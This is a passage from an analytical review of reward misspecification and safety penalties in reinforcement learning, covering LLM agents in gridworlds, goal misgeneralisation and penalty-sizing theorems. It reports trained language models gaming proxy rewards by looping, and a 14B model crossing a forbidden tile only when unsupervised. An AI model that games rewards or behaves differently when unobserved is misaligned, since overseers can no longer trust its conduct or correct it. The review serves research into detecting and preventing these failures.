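| Qwen3-235B-Thinking, not trained on the grid | 24 | 48 |
| GPT-5-mini, not trained on the grid | 9 | 13 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct, not trained on the grid | −20 | −9 |

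The trained models learned to step on and off an arrow repeatedly and collected almost all the available observed reward. Çağatan and Zhao give the maximum as about 50, but that figure fits the original 100-step episodes. They stopped the 14B run before it had fully converged, though it had reached the same loop as the others.

Going round the track would have earned the models slightly more than their imperfect back-and-forth loop did, so the proxy does not favor the loop. The models presumably settled on the loop because it is easier to find, since it takes only one step forward and one step back, while a lap takes eight correct moves. Once a model has mastered the loop, the proxy gives it almost no incentive to change, because perfect loops and perfect laps earn the same reward.

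Çağatan and Zhao conclude that training fails to improve hidden performance and can make it worse. Their measurements from before training don't support this for Boat Race. The untrained Qwen2.5 models drifted anticlockwise, which is backwards, and had hidden scores between −29 and −23. Training raised these scores to about 0, which means the boat made no progress. The proxy therefore worked by the third grade of recovery, even though the gap between observed and hidden reward widened.

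They also report reward hacking in GPT-5-mini, an OpenAI model that they didn't train. Its average hidden score is higher than its average observed score, which isn't evidence of reward hacking but doesn't rule it out either. The observed score subtracts a point per step and the hidden score doesn't, so even a model that sails perfect laps has a higher hidden score.

The claim that the model hacked its reward is based on the path it took. In one episode, GPT-5-mini moved back and forth between two cells from step 36 until the end, and the model wrote in its reasoning that it had been oscillating. But its average hidden score of 12.66 means nearly 13 net moves clockwise, or about one and a half laps, so it usually made some progress. The prompt also gave the model the grid, its own symbol and the available moves but didn't mention the reward, and a model can fall into a loop like this without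 trying to collect points.

Qwen3-235B-Instruct is an even weaker example. Çağatan and Zhao describe its behaviour as an exploit, but its observed reward was 45 points below what the back-and-forth loop earns, so it seems to have wandered instead. When they told it to complete laps, its hidden score rose from −9 to 22, still less than half the score of Qwen3-235B-Thinking without that instruction.

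### Crossing the tile when nobody watches

In another grid, Absent Supervisor, a yellow tile lies on the shortest route to the goal. A supervisor is present in half of the episodes, and the agent can see whether the supervisor is there. Stepping on the tile lowers the agent's reward by 30 points only when the supervisor is present. The hidden score always subtracts the 30 points, because the designer wants the agent to take the long route whether or not it is supervised.

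| Model or behaviour | Observed reward | Hidden reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5-mini, not trained on the grid | 28 | 13 |
| Qwen2.5-7B after training (two of three runs) | about 25 | about 10 |
| Qwen2.5-14B after training | about 40 | about 25 |
| Long route every time (estimate) | about 40 | about 40 |

An agent that crosses the tile in every unsupervised episode loses 30 hidden points in half of its episodes, so its hidden score averages 15 points below its observed score. This matches the gap for all three models. Çağatan and Zhao describe the gap as narrower at 14B, but their rounded figures give about 15 points at both sizes.

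The observed scores suggest that the models differ in what they do under supervision. A model that also crosses the tile when the supervisor is present loses another 15 points of observed reward on average, which would account for the difference between the 7B and 14B models. If so, the 7B model had not learned to exploit the supervisor's absence. It took the shortcut whether or not the supervisor was present, and would have earned more on the long route, even by the proxy. The 14B model had learned to behave differently when unobserved, which is the failure the grid was built to reveal, but it had the higher hidden score because it avoided the tile half the time.

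Both models also had very low average hidden rewards before training, −56 and −62.5, so here too training on the proxy raised the true return a long way, though not all the way.

Çağatan and Zhao tried several remedies:

- GRPO, their training algorithm, judges each attempt as a whole. They replaced it with GiGPO, which also compares different actions from the same state.
- They told the model to consider unexplored areas and to question whether the obvious move was best.
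- They showed the model its last ten steps instead of its last two.
- They added a bonus for randomness in the model's choice of words.

None of these stopped the models from converging on the shortcut. The exploration prompt only delayed this. The small randomness bonus made no difference, and a bonus ten times larger produced incoherent output.

They blame the failures on poor exploration, because the models settled on a rewarding habit before trying the safe route. That explains why the 7B model earned less than it could have. But even perfect exploration would not make these agents safe. The policy with the highest observed reward in Absent Supervisor crosses the tile whenever the supervisor is away, and a better explorer would find that policy sooner. In Boat Race, it would find two equally rewarding policies, only one of which makes progress around the track. Only a different reward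 or other information about what the designer wants could reliably separate them.

Training worked well in Distributional Shift, where the agent has to avoid lava and the observed and hidden rewards are identical. The two rewards are also identical in Island Navigation, but most of the models trained on it learned to walk into the water.

The tomato grid gives a clearer sign of exploitation among the untrained models, because both scores count watered plants. GPT-5-mini had an observed score of 13.26 and a hidden score of 3.41, which fits a model that spends time with the bucket over its head. Qwen3-235B-Instruct scored 5.01 on both, the highest hidden score of the four.

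A high hidden score can also be misleading. In the off-switch grid, the agent has to pass through a cell that shuts it down half the time, and a button elsewhere disables the shutdown. The designer wants the agent to leave the button alone. Qwen3-235B-Thinking had an almost perfect hidden score of 41, but its reasoning showed that it mistook the shutdown cell for an item to collect. When it was shut down, it concluded that it had picked the item up. Its good behaviour depended on a misunderstanding that might not recur in a different grid.

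### Covering dirt instead of removing it

Boat Race gives equal proxy rewards to good and bad behaviour almost by accident. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) deliberately creates such a tie in a room of 25 cells, four of which are dirty and one of which holds a bin. A robot can carry dirt to the bin one unit at a time, or it can cover the dirt with a rug. The proxy reward comes from a cheap sensor that counts the cells that look clean, while the true reward counts the units of dirt in the bin.

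Osei first wrote two policies by hand and ran them in 20 random layouts. The policy that covers dirt averaged 24.0 on the sensor-based proxy reward and 0.0 on the true reward. The policy that carries dirt to the bin averaged 23.9 on the proxy and 3.6 on the true reward. An untouched room scores 20 on the proxy, so both policies' proxy scores are close to the top of a narrow range.

An agent trained for 500 episodes on the sensor reading, with potential-based shaping, scored 23 on the sensor reading and 0 on the true reward. It covered dirt twice and delivered none. As in Boat Race, the good behaviour takes a long sequence of actions, while the bad behaviour takes only one.

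The remedy relies on simple bookkeeping. Any dirt that has disappeared from the sensor's view must be in the bin, under a rug or still in the robot's grip. It follows that

proxy gain = deliveries + covered units + units never delivered.

If the designer subtracts a penalty for each unit in the last two categories, the agent no longer gains from fooling the sensor. The designer can do that in this room because there are only two ways to fool the sensor and both are easy to count.

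A second agent, trained with a penalty of 2 points for each such unit, stopped using the rug and delivered two of the four units. But Osei also trained it for 800 episodes instead of 500, and took half of each training batch from demonstrations of honest cleaning. In an earlier version, the demonstrations gradually disappeared from the agent's memory, and its true return fell back towards that of the first agent. So the demonstrations seem to have mattered a great deal, and the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty.

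The bookkeeping check also contains a discrepancy. Osei gives proxy gains of 2 for the first agent and 3 for the second, yet both finish at 23 in the same layout. At least one of these numbers must be wrong, but the discrepancy doesn't affect the contrast between no deliveries and two.

### False successes and missed successes

The cleaning sensor registers a clean floor when the dirt is only covered, which is a false positive. A sensor can also miss a real success, which is a false negative. Lin, Baweja and Held (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth State*, compared the two errors on a simulated robot arm that has to move its hand to a given point.

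The true reward was positive when the hand was close enough to the target and negative otherwise. Lin and colleagues randomly turned a share of the negative rewards positive in some training runs (false positives) and a share of the positive rewards negative in others (false negatives). The arm still learned the task even when the rate of false negatives was very high, but its performance dropped sharply as the rate of false positives rose.

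Part of the reason is that failures far outnumber successes early in training. Suppose the hand is at the target on 1% of steps. With a 10% false negative rate, nine out of ten successes still earn a positive reward, but a 10% false positive rate gives the arm a false reward on 9.9% of steps, so about ten out of every eleven positive rewards are false.

If random errors of this kind are independent, the true and proxy rewards still rank all policies alike. Suppose a step at the target earns +1 and any other step earns −1. A false positive rate of p raises the average reward for a step away from the target to −1 + 2p, which shrinks the advantage of a step at the target from 2 to 2(1 − p). A false negative rate of p shrinks it by the same amount, so the greater harm from false positives must come from the noise they add to learning.

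A real camera tends to make the same mistake in the same place, like the misplaced camera above the grid robot. An agent can learn to return to a place that produces false positives, and then the best policy does change. A false negative in a fixed place does less damage if the agent can still be rewarded for succeeding elsewhere. Lin and colleagues make this argument, but their test used the arm's exact position and random errors, so it doesn't measure the effect of persistent errors.

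They then designed a reward for camera images that has no false positives, because it is positive only if the current image exactly matches an image of the goal. In practice, two images never match exactly, so the arm would never receive a positive reward. The learning algorithm therefore relabels its experience after the arm reaches some position, treating the image from that position as if it had been the goal. It also discards failures that look like unrecognised successes.

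In three simulated tasks, this method did nearly as well as training on the true positions. In the hardest task, pushing a rope into a given shape, it was the only method besides the true reward that learned the task reasonably well. Agents trained on rewards from learned image features found states that gave high proxy reward without reaching the goal. A real robot arm also learned to reach targets with the exact-match reward. These comparisons used only two training runs per method, but like the first test, they suggest that missing most successes can be tolerable if the agent is never rewarded for a failure.

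### Reward models judged by a larger reward model

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used the same design as Razin and colleagues. A large reward model, which they called the gold model, simulated the true reward, and smaller reward models trained on its preferences served as proxies. They optimised a language model's output against the proxies and measured how the gold model's score for that output changed.

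Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) summarise the result in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. At first, the gold reward rises in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised model and the initial one, so doubling the gain takes four times the divergence. Beyond some point, the gold reward falls. Later researchers found the same rise and fall in methods that train directly on preferences without a separate reward model. Gao and colleagues also varied the amount of preference data but found no clean formula for its effect.

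Aouad and colleagues derive one from a simplified model, in which each possible reply has a gold reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Annotators make M comparisons between pairs of replies, and a share p of all replies is relevant to any given prompt. The average gain in gold reward over the initial model is then at most

σ√(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}).

The first limit, σ√(2K), comes from the divergence. For any positive t, a standard inequality limits the gain to K/t + tσ²/2. This limit is tightest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K).

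The second limit comes from the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M different replies, of which about 2pM are relevant to a prompt. The comparisons provide no information about other replies, so the best anyone can do is pick the best of the 2pM relevant ones. The highest of N draws from a normal distribution is on average at most σ√(2 ln N) above the mean, a bound that grows very slowly with N.

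If p is 1%, for example, 10,000 comparisons give a logarithm of about 5.3 and a maximum gain of 3.3σ, while a million give about 9.9 and 4.4σ. A hundred times as much data therefore raises the maximum gain by little more than a third. The formula also suggests how far to optimise. With 10,000 comparisons, a divergence above 5.3 can't raise the maximum gain and gives the policy more room to exploit the proxy's errors.

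The same slow growth holds when the annotators make random mistakes. Aouad and colleagues also prove that a well-chosen set of comparisons can achieve a gain of the same order as the limit. Their formula gives the achievable gain but doesn't predict how steeply the gold reward falls when someone optimises a poor proxy too far.

The test of the formula used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons to train proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. It involved 600 replies to each of 1,000 prompts, and the two optimisation methods were picking the best of several replies and giving high-scoring replies more probability. The formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in gold reward and fitted much better than growth in proportion to M or √M. This is good evidence that more preference data brings quickly diminishing returns. It is less direct evidence about reinforcement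 learning, because neither method updates a policy step by step.

### A correct reward and a wrong goal

In all these experiments, the training reward differs from what the designer wants, but an agent can also fail when the reward is exactly right. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which the player avoids enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 points for reaching the coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level during training.

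Langosco and colleagues then moved the coin to random places. The agents still dodged obstacles skilfully, but they mostly ran past the coin to the end of the level. In the training levels, heading right and heading for the coin had always earned the same reward, so nothing in the agents' experience distinguished the two goals. Demonstrations are ambiguous in the same way when several rewards explain them equally well.

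The CoinRun agent's failure is called goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new environment but pursues a goal other than the one its reward defines. The agent's scores distinguish this from reward hacking. The boat in the lagoon, an example of reward hacking, had a high training reward and a low true one. The CoinRun agent scores poorly in the new levels even on the reward it was trained with.

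Goal misgeneralization also differs from ordinary incompetence. To distinguish the two, Langosco and colleagues compare how probable an agent's path would be if it were pursuing some goal with how probable the path would be if the agent were following a rule without one. In a small grid, an agent walked to the goal's old location by a path that was millions of times more probable under the first assumption. For an agent that got stuck after its starting point changed, the second assumption fitted slightly better. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

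In some experiments, the agents learned to pursue something other than a location. One agent was trained to reach a yellow line in a maze. Given a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, it went for the gem 89% of the time. In another game, agents earned reward for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys. When keys outnumbered chests instead, the agents treated keys as a goal in themselves, going out of their way to collect them all before opening the last chest, although half of the keys were useless.

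Even parts of the same agent can learn different goals. Each CoinRun agent had an actor, which chose the moves, and a critic, which estimated future reward and guided the actor's training. The critic gave its highest estimates when the agent was next to the wall at the end of the level, whether or not a coin was there. When Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, the actor walked through it and kept going right in all 114 cases where it reached the wall.

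The reward is already correct, so the way to improve the agents' behaviour is to change the training levels. When the coin was placed randomly in just 2% of them, agents collected it far more reliably in the new levels, and more randomisation helped further. A little variety is not always enough, however. In a maze where the goal during training was always in the top right corner, Langosco and colleagues gradually enlarged the region in which it could appear, and the agents kept relying on its location until that region was quite large.

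## Calculations of how large a penalty must be

Many of the rewards described so far include a penalty for something the agent must not do, such as 50 points for entering the water or 30 for crossing the tile. If the penalty is too small, the policy that earns the most reward may still include the forbidden action, because it gains more than the penalty takes away. Several researchers have calculated how large a penalty must be to prevent this.

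### A threshold for avoiding failure

A car speeding towards a pedestrian may reach a state where braking can no longer prevent a collision. Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, call such a state irrecoverable. They calculated how large the penalty for a collision must be for the best policy to avoid irrecoverable states as well as collisions.

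Suppose ordinary rewards lie between r_min and r_max, and an unsafe action leads to an unsafe state within H steps whatever the agent does next. The agent then stays in the unsafe state forever and pays C at every step. At best, it collects r_max for H steps before that, so its discounted return is at most

[r_max(1 − γ^H) − Cγ^H] / (1 − γ).

An agent that takes a safe action instead can stay safe forever. At worst it collects r_min at every step, for a return of r_min/(1 − γ). The safe action is therefore certain to be better if r_max(1 − γ^H) − Cγ^H is less than r_min, which means

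C > (r_max − r_min)/γ^H − r_max.

With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, C must exceed about 0.11 for H = 10 and 1.73 for H = 100. These numbers look small because the penalty applies at every step forever. The equivalent one-time penalties, C/(1 − γ), are about 11 and 173. A larger H raises the threshold because the agent can collect more reward before it fails, and because a penalty that starts later is discounted more.

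The threshold also depends on the minimum and maximum rewards. If rewards run from −1 to 0, as they do when the agent loses reward for taking time, C must exceed 1.11 or 2.73. Otherwise the agent could lose less reward by failing than by continuing.

The designer needs a list of the unsafe states and an upper limit on H, but does not need to list the irrecoverable states. The proof also requires a deterministic environment, so that an agent in a safe state can remain safe with certainty.

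Thomas and colleagues sketch a version for random environments. After a safe action, the agent can keep its chance of ever failing below p. After any other action, it fails within H steps with a probability of at least q. Their formula gives a sufficient penalty only if qγ^H is greater than p, because a higher C also lowers the value of the safe action, which still carries some risk. But they remark that q can't exceed p, which would mean the condition never holds. It can hold if the actions fall into two well-separated groups. For example, if safe actions keep the risk below 5% and all others lead to failure within ten steps at least 90% of the time, C must exceed about 0.24 with rewards between 0 and 1.

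In *Safe Value Functions*, Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) prove a similar result for a one-time penalty on failure, again in a deterministic environment. Once the penalty exceeds some finite threshold, the best policies under the penalized reward are exactly the best safe policies, and raising the penalty further doesn't change which policies are best.

Massiani and colleagues give the example of a robot on a shelf. It loses 1 point per second until it reaches the far end, gains 1 point per second while falling off the near end, and receives the penalty when it hits the ground. If the shelf takes five seconds to cross and rewards lose 63% of their value with each second of delay, the penalty must exceed 4.4 for a one-second fall and 295 for a five-second fall. They therefore recommend penalizing the earliest event that makes failure inevitable, which here is going over the edge.

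Careless reward shaping raises the penalty required. A reward given only for success needs almost no penalty, since an agent that fails earns nothing. In a simulated satellite task, a reward of 1 for being near the right orbit at any speed required a penalty of 111, because the satellite could collect the reward on its way to a crash.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Contrastive Risk Prediction* (Zhang and Guo, 2022) penalizes the agent at every step in proportion to a learned estimate of the risk. Suppose the risk rises steadily from zero along a path to failure, and a step counts as unsafe once the risk passes one half. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, the paper's bound on the penalty factor is about 4.1 for H = 10 and 5.3 for H = 100. The bound grows slowly with H because the agent is penalized long before it fails. The proof assumes that safe paths incur no penalty, which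 an imperfect risk estimate wouldn't guarantee.

### The smallest sufficient penalty

Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, look for the smallest penalty that makes the best policy minimise the chance of reaching an unsafe state, whatever the other rewards are. They consider tasks without discounting in which every episode ends at a goal or in an unsafe state. Their answer, which they call the Minmax penalty, is a reward at unsafe states of

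(R_min − R_max) × D/K,

or R_min if that is lower. D is the longest expected time to the end of an episode, from any state and under any policy that is sure to finish. K measures how much the agent controls its own safety. It is the smallest difference in the chance of ending safely between two policies, leaving aside policies that are equally safe. K is 1 in a deterministic environment and approaches 0 as the outcome becomes a matter of luck.

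The product (R_max − R_min) × D is an upper bound on how much reward an agent could gain by choosing the less safe policy. Dividing by K raises the penalty when careful behaviour prevents only some of the accidents. In the paper's simplest example, each move costs 1 point, the goal is two moves away and an unsafe state is one move away. Without randomness, the penalty must exceed 2. If a quarter of the moves go wrong, K falls to 0.5, which doubles the penalty given by the formula.

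Nangue Tasse and colleagues also state that with any milder penalty the best policy is unsafe, whatever the other rewards are. The grid robot is a counterexample. Its ordinary rewards run from −1 to 49, and without a time limit its longest route takes 16 steps, so the formula gives −50 × 16 = −800. But the six-step route was already the best policy under the reward that had no penalty for drowning. The Minmax penalty is always enough under their assumptions, but a particular task may need far less.

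Calculating D and K would require knowing how every policy behaves, so the agent estimates the penalty from quantities it already learns. The algorithm keeps track of the lowest and highest rewards and the lowest and highest estimates of future return so far. When the agent enters an unsafe state, the algorithm replaces its reward with

min(lowest reward, lowest estimate − highest estimate).

This treats K as 1. If the environment is random, accidents lower the estimates, which makes the next penalty larger. The penalty starts at zero and can only grow, because the algorithm never discards an extreme value.

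They want the smallest penalty because they expect larger ones to slow learning. Larger penalties did slow learning when they computed policies for the two-move example. They don't derive this effect in general, but a version of the grid where the robot can slip shows how it could arise. Suppose the robot values a step along the water's edge at 42 and moves this estimate a tenth of the way towards each new outcome. One slip lowers the estimate to about 33 if the penalty is 50, but to about −42 if the penalty is 800, which is worse than the −20 for standing still. The robot may then avoid the step for a long time, even if slips are rare.

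### Setting a budget instead of a penalty

In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, which accompanies OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), a set of simulated navigation tasks, Ray, Achiam and Amodei argue that designers can't work out before training which fixed penalty will produce the safety they want. For example, if a car earns money for each trip and pays a fixed fine for each collision, reckless driving is profitable when trips pay well enough. Under their approach, the designer would instead choose an acceptable collision rate and let training adjust the fine until the car meets it.

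Formally, the agent maximises its expected return J_r subject to J_c ≤ d, where J_c is its expected cost, such as collisions per episode, and d is the budget. The usual method trains the agent on J_r − λJ_c and regularly updates the multiplier λ:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_c − d)).

The multiplier is the current penalty per collision, and η sets how fast it changes. With a budget of 0.1 collisions per episode and η = 10, the multiplier rises by 4 at each update if the robot collides in half of its episodes. If the collision rate falls to 0.05, the multiplier falls by 0.5 per update.

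*Power-Budgeted Underwater Vehicle Control via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) replaces a hand-set weight on energy use with such a multiplier, with measured power as the constrained quantity. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, describe a search for a fixed coefficient that would remove half of a neural network's parameters. The search took seven training runs, while a constrained method can solve the problem in one.

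The budget applies only to the average, as *Should Service Requirements Be Scalarized or Constrained When Minimizing Costs?* (2026) points out for heating and cooling control. A robot can therefore meet its collision budget even if it collides often in one corridor, as long as it rarely collides in most of the others.

The multiplier can also oscillate, according to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Because the multiplier accumulates past violations, it is still high when the agent has become safe. The agent then becomes too cautious, the multiplier falls, and the violations return. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists two established remedies. One uses a controller from engineering to damp the oscillation, and the other adds a quadratic penalty. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian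 Methods* (2026) proposes a controller that also estimates disturbances and compensates for them.

Adjusting the multiplier can be slow, and it can also produce a bad final policy. In another example from Massiani and colleagues, an agent can stay safe and earn nothing, or take an action that earns 1 point and then leads to failure. The budget allows the risky action 10% of the time. The best policy always takes the risk if the penalty is below 10 and never does if it is above 10. At exactly 10, every policy is equally good, including the one that always fails. An adjusted multiplier might hover around 10 and produce the right average over time, but the final policy could still take the risk far too often or too rarely. A budget of zero avoids this problem if the agent can rule out failure, because the best policy then doesn't need to mix safe and unsafe actions.

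Ramirez and colleagues prove that fixed coefficients can fail in a similar way outside reinforcement learning. In their example, every coefficient below 1 ignores the constraint and every coefficient above 1 satisfies it far more strictly than necessary. An adjusted multiplier found the right solution, but only with enough damping.

### Why a beginner may refuse to try

The threshold proofs assume that the agent behaves perfectly after the action being evaluated, but a learner evaluates an action by the results of its own later behavior, which includes mistakes early in training.

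Consider a robot that gains 10 points at the goal, pays C for a collision and gets 0 for standing still. If each attempt ends in a collision with probability p and otherwise at the goal, the expected return from trying is 10(1 − p) − Cp. Trying therefore pays only if

C < 10(1 − p)/p.

| Collision probability | Trying pays if the penalty is below | Expected return from trying with a penalty of 100 |
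| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 (beginner) | 10 | −45 |
| 0.25 | 30 | −17.5 |
| 0.1 | 90 | −1 |
| 0.05 (skilled) | 190 | 4.5 |

A collision penalty of 100 works for a trained robot but keeps an untrained one from attempting the task. Attempting it has a higher expected reward than not attempting it only when the probability of a collision is below about 9%, and the robot can reduce that probability to this level only through practice.

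Keeping the penalty low throughout may not work either. Suppose the skilled robot can choose between a fast route, with a collision probability of 0.15, and a careful route, with a probability of 0.05 but only 7 points on arrival because of the delay. The expected returns are 8.5 − 0.15C and 6.65 − 0.05C, so the careful route is better only if C exceeds 18.5. The beginner stops trying when C reaches 10, so no fixed penalty can both keep the beginner trying and make the careful route better for the skilled robot.

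A large penalty does give a robot that is still learning a stronger incentive to steer well. While the robot attempts every crossing, cutting its collision probability by one percentage point is worth 0.2 points with a penalty of 10 and 1.1 points with a penalty of 100. But this incentive shrinks as the robot attempts fewer crossings, and disappears once it stands still. The outcome depends on whether the robot first learns to steer or to stay put, and the break-even formula can't predict which. Thomas and colleagues found that a larger penalty C reduced violations but slowed the growth of reward.

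If no robot can do better than a 5% collision rate, a penalty above 190 also makes standing still the best policy. This doesn't contradict the theorem in *ROSARL*, which assumes that an agent that never finishes has an unlimited loss. Massiani and colleagues' theorem doesn't apply either, because it requires that the agent can avoid failure with certainty. They expect penalties to harm the best policy when it can't. They warn that even when it can, very large penalties may lead to poor exploration, and recommend the smallest penalty that is large enough.

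An adjusted multiplier can avoid the conflict between beginner and expert. It usually starts at zero, so the beginner can practise while collisions carry little penalty. If the multiplier then rises too fast and the robot stops moving, the collisions stop too. With a collision budget above zero, the multiplier then falls until moving earns a higher return than standing still, but with a budget of zero the update can never lower the multiplier, so the robot has no incentive to start moving again. Starting at zero also causes many early collisions. That may be acceptable in a simulator, but Ray and colleagues want agents to respect safety limits during training as well.

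## Navigation experiments that vary the penalty

The break-even calculation predicts that a penalty can keep a beginner from trying a task that a trained agent would find worthwhile. Experimenters can test this by training the same agent under different penalties. They need to record its success rate as well as its collisions, because an agent can avoid collisions by not moving. The results differ widely. In one maze, a tiny penalty stopped every agent from reaching the goal. In simulated houses, a small penalty nearly halved collisions. For a robot arm, a 25-fold increase in the penalty made no clear difference.

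### Agents that stopped taking risks

*Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen, 2026) trained agents on MysteryPath, a grid game. The agent sees its own position and the goal, but not the path between them. If it steps off the path, it falls and goes back to the start. The path stays the same for an episode of up to 128 steps and then changes, so the agent has to find each path by trial and error and remember what it has found.

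The basic reward is 1 point for reaching the goal. A second version also subtracts 1/128 of a point for each step off the path, so an agent that left the path on every step would lose only 1 point in total. Malegaonkar and colleagues trained six kinds of neural network, five with a memory and one without, for 20 million steps each. They repeated every training run with 10 random seeds (starting points for the random number generator). In some runs, they added an exploration bonus, an extra reward for reaching unfamiliar situations. The table shows average success rates.

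| Network | Goal reward only | With penalty | Penalty and E3B bonus | Penalty and NovelD bonus |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GRU | 14% | 0% | 17% | 13% |
| LSTM | 14% | 0% | 17% | 13% |
| RetNet | 16% | 0% | 55% | 57% |
| GatedDeltaNet | 17% | 0% | 58% | 59% |
| Mamba-2 | 20% | 0% | 31% | 25% |
| No memory | 6% | 0% | 0% | 1% |

With the penalty and no bonus, the agents learned never to fall. They moved at random among cells they had already found to be safe until time ran out. They never reached the goal in 20 million steps, so they never received the reward that could have changed their behaviour. In the runs that Malegaonkar and colleagues checked, agents with a bonus first reached the goal within 10,000 steps.

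The paper argues that the penalty leaves the best policy unchanged because falls are avoidable. Strictly speaking, only an agent that already knew the path could avoid every fall, but the best policy surely still heads for the goal. GatedDeltaNet agents with a bonus fell about 7 times per episode, which lost them 7/128 ≈ 0.05 points, and reached the goal about 60% of the time, which earned them about 0.6. Ignoring discounting, taking risks increases an agent's average reward only if its success rate is higher than its number of falls per episode divided by 128. Early in training, an agent that reaches the goal once in 100 episodes therefore loses reward on average if it falls more than about 1.3 times per episode.

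The bonuses brought the networks with memory back to about the level they reached with a bonus and no penalty. The network without memory gained nothing, because it couldn't store the path it had explored. E3B's bonus per step was 2.6 times the size of the penalty and NovelD's was 0.3 times, yet both worked. Malegaonkar and colleagues conclude that a bonus doesn't have to be larger than the penalty. That may not follow, because NovelD gives a bonus only on some first visits. If 0.3 is an average over all steps, the bonus on the few steps that lead somewhere new could still exceed the penalty.

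A bonus can also reduce success. In two trial runs without the penalty, success fell to zero when the bonus was roughly tripled. When the reward function already rewarded progress along the path, adding the E3B bonus lowered RetNet's success rate from 75% to 61%.

Agents can get stuck even without a penalty. Another version of the game instead gave them less than a thousandth of a point for stepping on a cell they had already visited, which cut the success rates of the networks with memory to between 2% and 7%. In both versions, an agent early in training scores slightly higher on visited cells than on new ones, either because new cells carry a penalty or because visited cells carry a reward.

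Malegaonkar and colleagues also tried a penalty in a second maze, MemoryS13. The agent sees an object near the start, walks down a corridor and has to choose the matching object at the end. A penalty of 1/845 per move, in episodes of up to 845 steps, caused no collapse. Three of the five networks with memory stayed at about 50%, the success rate expected from guessing. The other two fell from 76% to 68% and from 86% to 79%. These drops are small compared with the differences between seeds.

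The paper's explanation is that this maze has nowhere to rest without a penalty, but its appendix describes a penalty-free action called a sanctuary. A likelier explanation is that guessing earns much more than the agent loses by walking. An agent that walks to the end and picks at random earns 0.5 points on average, while the penalty for a walk of 50 moves is 0.06. Walking to the end is therefore worthwhile long before the agent has learned to use its memory.

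### A crowd that looked efficient because it stood still

Kwiatkowski, Kalogeiton and colleagues (2022) varied the collision penalty in *Understanding reinforcement learned crowds*, a predecessor to the pedestrian simulations described earlier. They gave each walker 10 points for reaching its goal and smaller rewards for approaching it and keeping a comfortable speed. The collision penalty applied at every step of contact, at 12 steps per second.

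In one scene, 12 walkers start around a circle and cross to the opposite side. Success was highest with a penalty of about 0.05 and fell when the penalty was smaller or larger. The penalty helped even though bumping into someone already slows a walker down, which might have been enough to make walkers avoid each other.

In another scene, 50 walkers meet where two corridors cross. Collisions and energy use changed much as expected for penalties up to 1. With a penalty of 20, most of the walkers stood still and never arrived. One second of contact would have subtracted 240 points, 24 times the reward for arriving. The success rate fell, but energy use was the lowest of any penalty tested, so ranking the runs by energy use would put this one first.

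Kwiatkowski and colleagues had chosen energy use as an independent check on the reward, but the check failed because the time limit was too short. With other settings for what the walkers could see and do, one group, half the crowd, often waited while the other walked through efficiently. Energy use again looked excellent, but the success rate stayed at 50%.

### Agents that ended the episode early

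An agent has an incentive to stand still when inaction carries no penalty. If every step is penalized and a failure ends the episode, the agent can lose less reward by failing quickly than by carrying on. This may be why the language models in Island Navigation learned to walk into the water.

Çağatan and Zhao trained the same Qwen2.5 models on this grid as on Boat Race. A model loses 1 point per step, so one that wanders for all 50 steps loses 50 points. One that drowns after five steps loses 5 points plus the penalty for entering the water. If none of the four attempts that GRPO compares reaches the goal, the one that drowns soonest can score highest, as long as the water penalty is smaller than the number of points saved by ending early.

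Çağatan and Zhao also found that the models mistook the water for the goal, probably because entering either one ends the episode. Their experiment can't separate the effect of this mistake from that of the step penalty, because they never varied the penalty. If the models still headed for the water when steps carried no penalty, the mistake would be the main problem. The task is easy for larger models, since four of them averaged between 44 and 46 points, close to the maximum, without any training on it. In one training run, a 14-billion-parameter model learned to reach the goal, but the result did not hold across seeds.

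Hao (2026), in *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation*, found a similar collapse when training a simulated robot arm to reach a target past two pillars. In preliminary runs, a collision ended the episode, and agents trained with only a collision penalty to keep them off the pillars ended up colliding in every episode.

Hao doesn't explain the collapse, but the reward used in the final experiment suggests a reason. At each step, the arm loses 0.05 points plus its distance from the target in metres. At 30 centimetres, it loses 0.35 points per step, but only 0.2 for a collision. Reaching the target earns 5 points, so a skilled arm should still go there, but an arm that hasn't yet learned how loses less by crashing at once. Hao avoided the collapse by letting the arm pass through the pillars and subtracting 0.2 points for every step inside one.

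### A larger penalty with the same clearance

In Hao's main experiment, the arm couldn't sense the pillars. Their usual positions were the same in every episode, so the arm could learn them from the penalties, but each pillar also drifted unpredictably by up to 15 millimetres. During training, the pillars had a radius of 30 millimetres. Hao then tested the trained arms on thicker pillars, counting an episode as a safe success if the arm reached the target without touching a pillar.

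The experiment compared larger collision penalties with a different remedy, called a potential field. This charges the arm for coming close to a pillar, before any contact. At a distance of d millimetres from the surface, for d up to 80, the charge per step is

1.5 × ((80 − d)/80)².

It is about 1.15 points at 10 millimetres and 0.24 at 48 millimetres. The last three columns give the safe success rate for pillars of different radii.

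| Reward | Seeds | Clearance in training layout | 30 mm | 40 mm | 55 mm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Collision penalty 0.2 | 30 | 9.6 mm | 92.5% | 32.9% | 9.5% |
| Collision penalty 5 | 10 | 9.9 mm | 94.8% | 24.4% | 8.8% |
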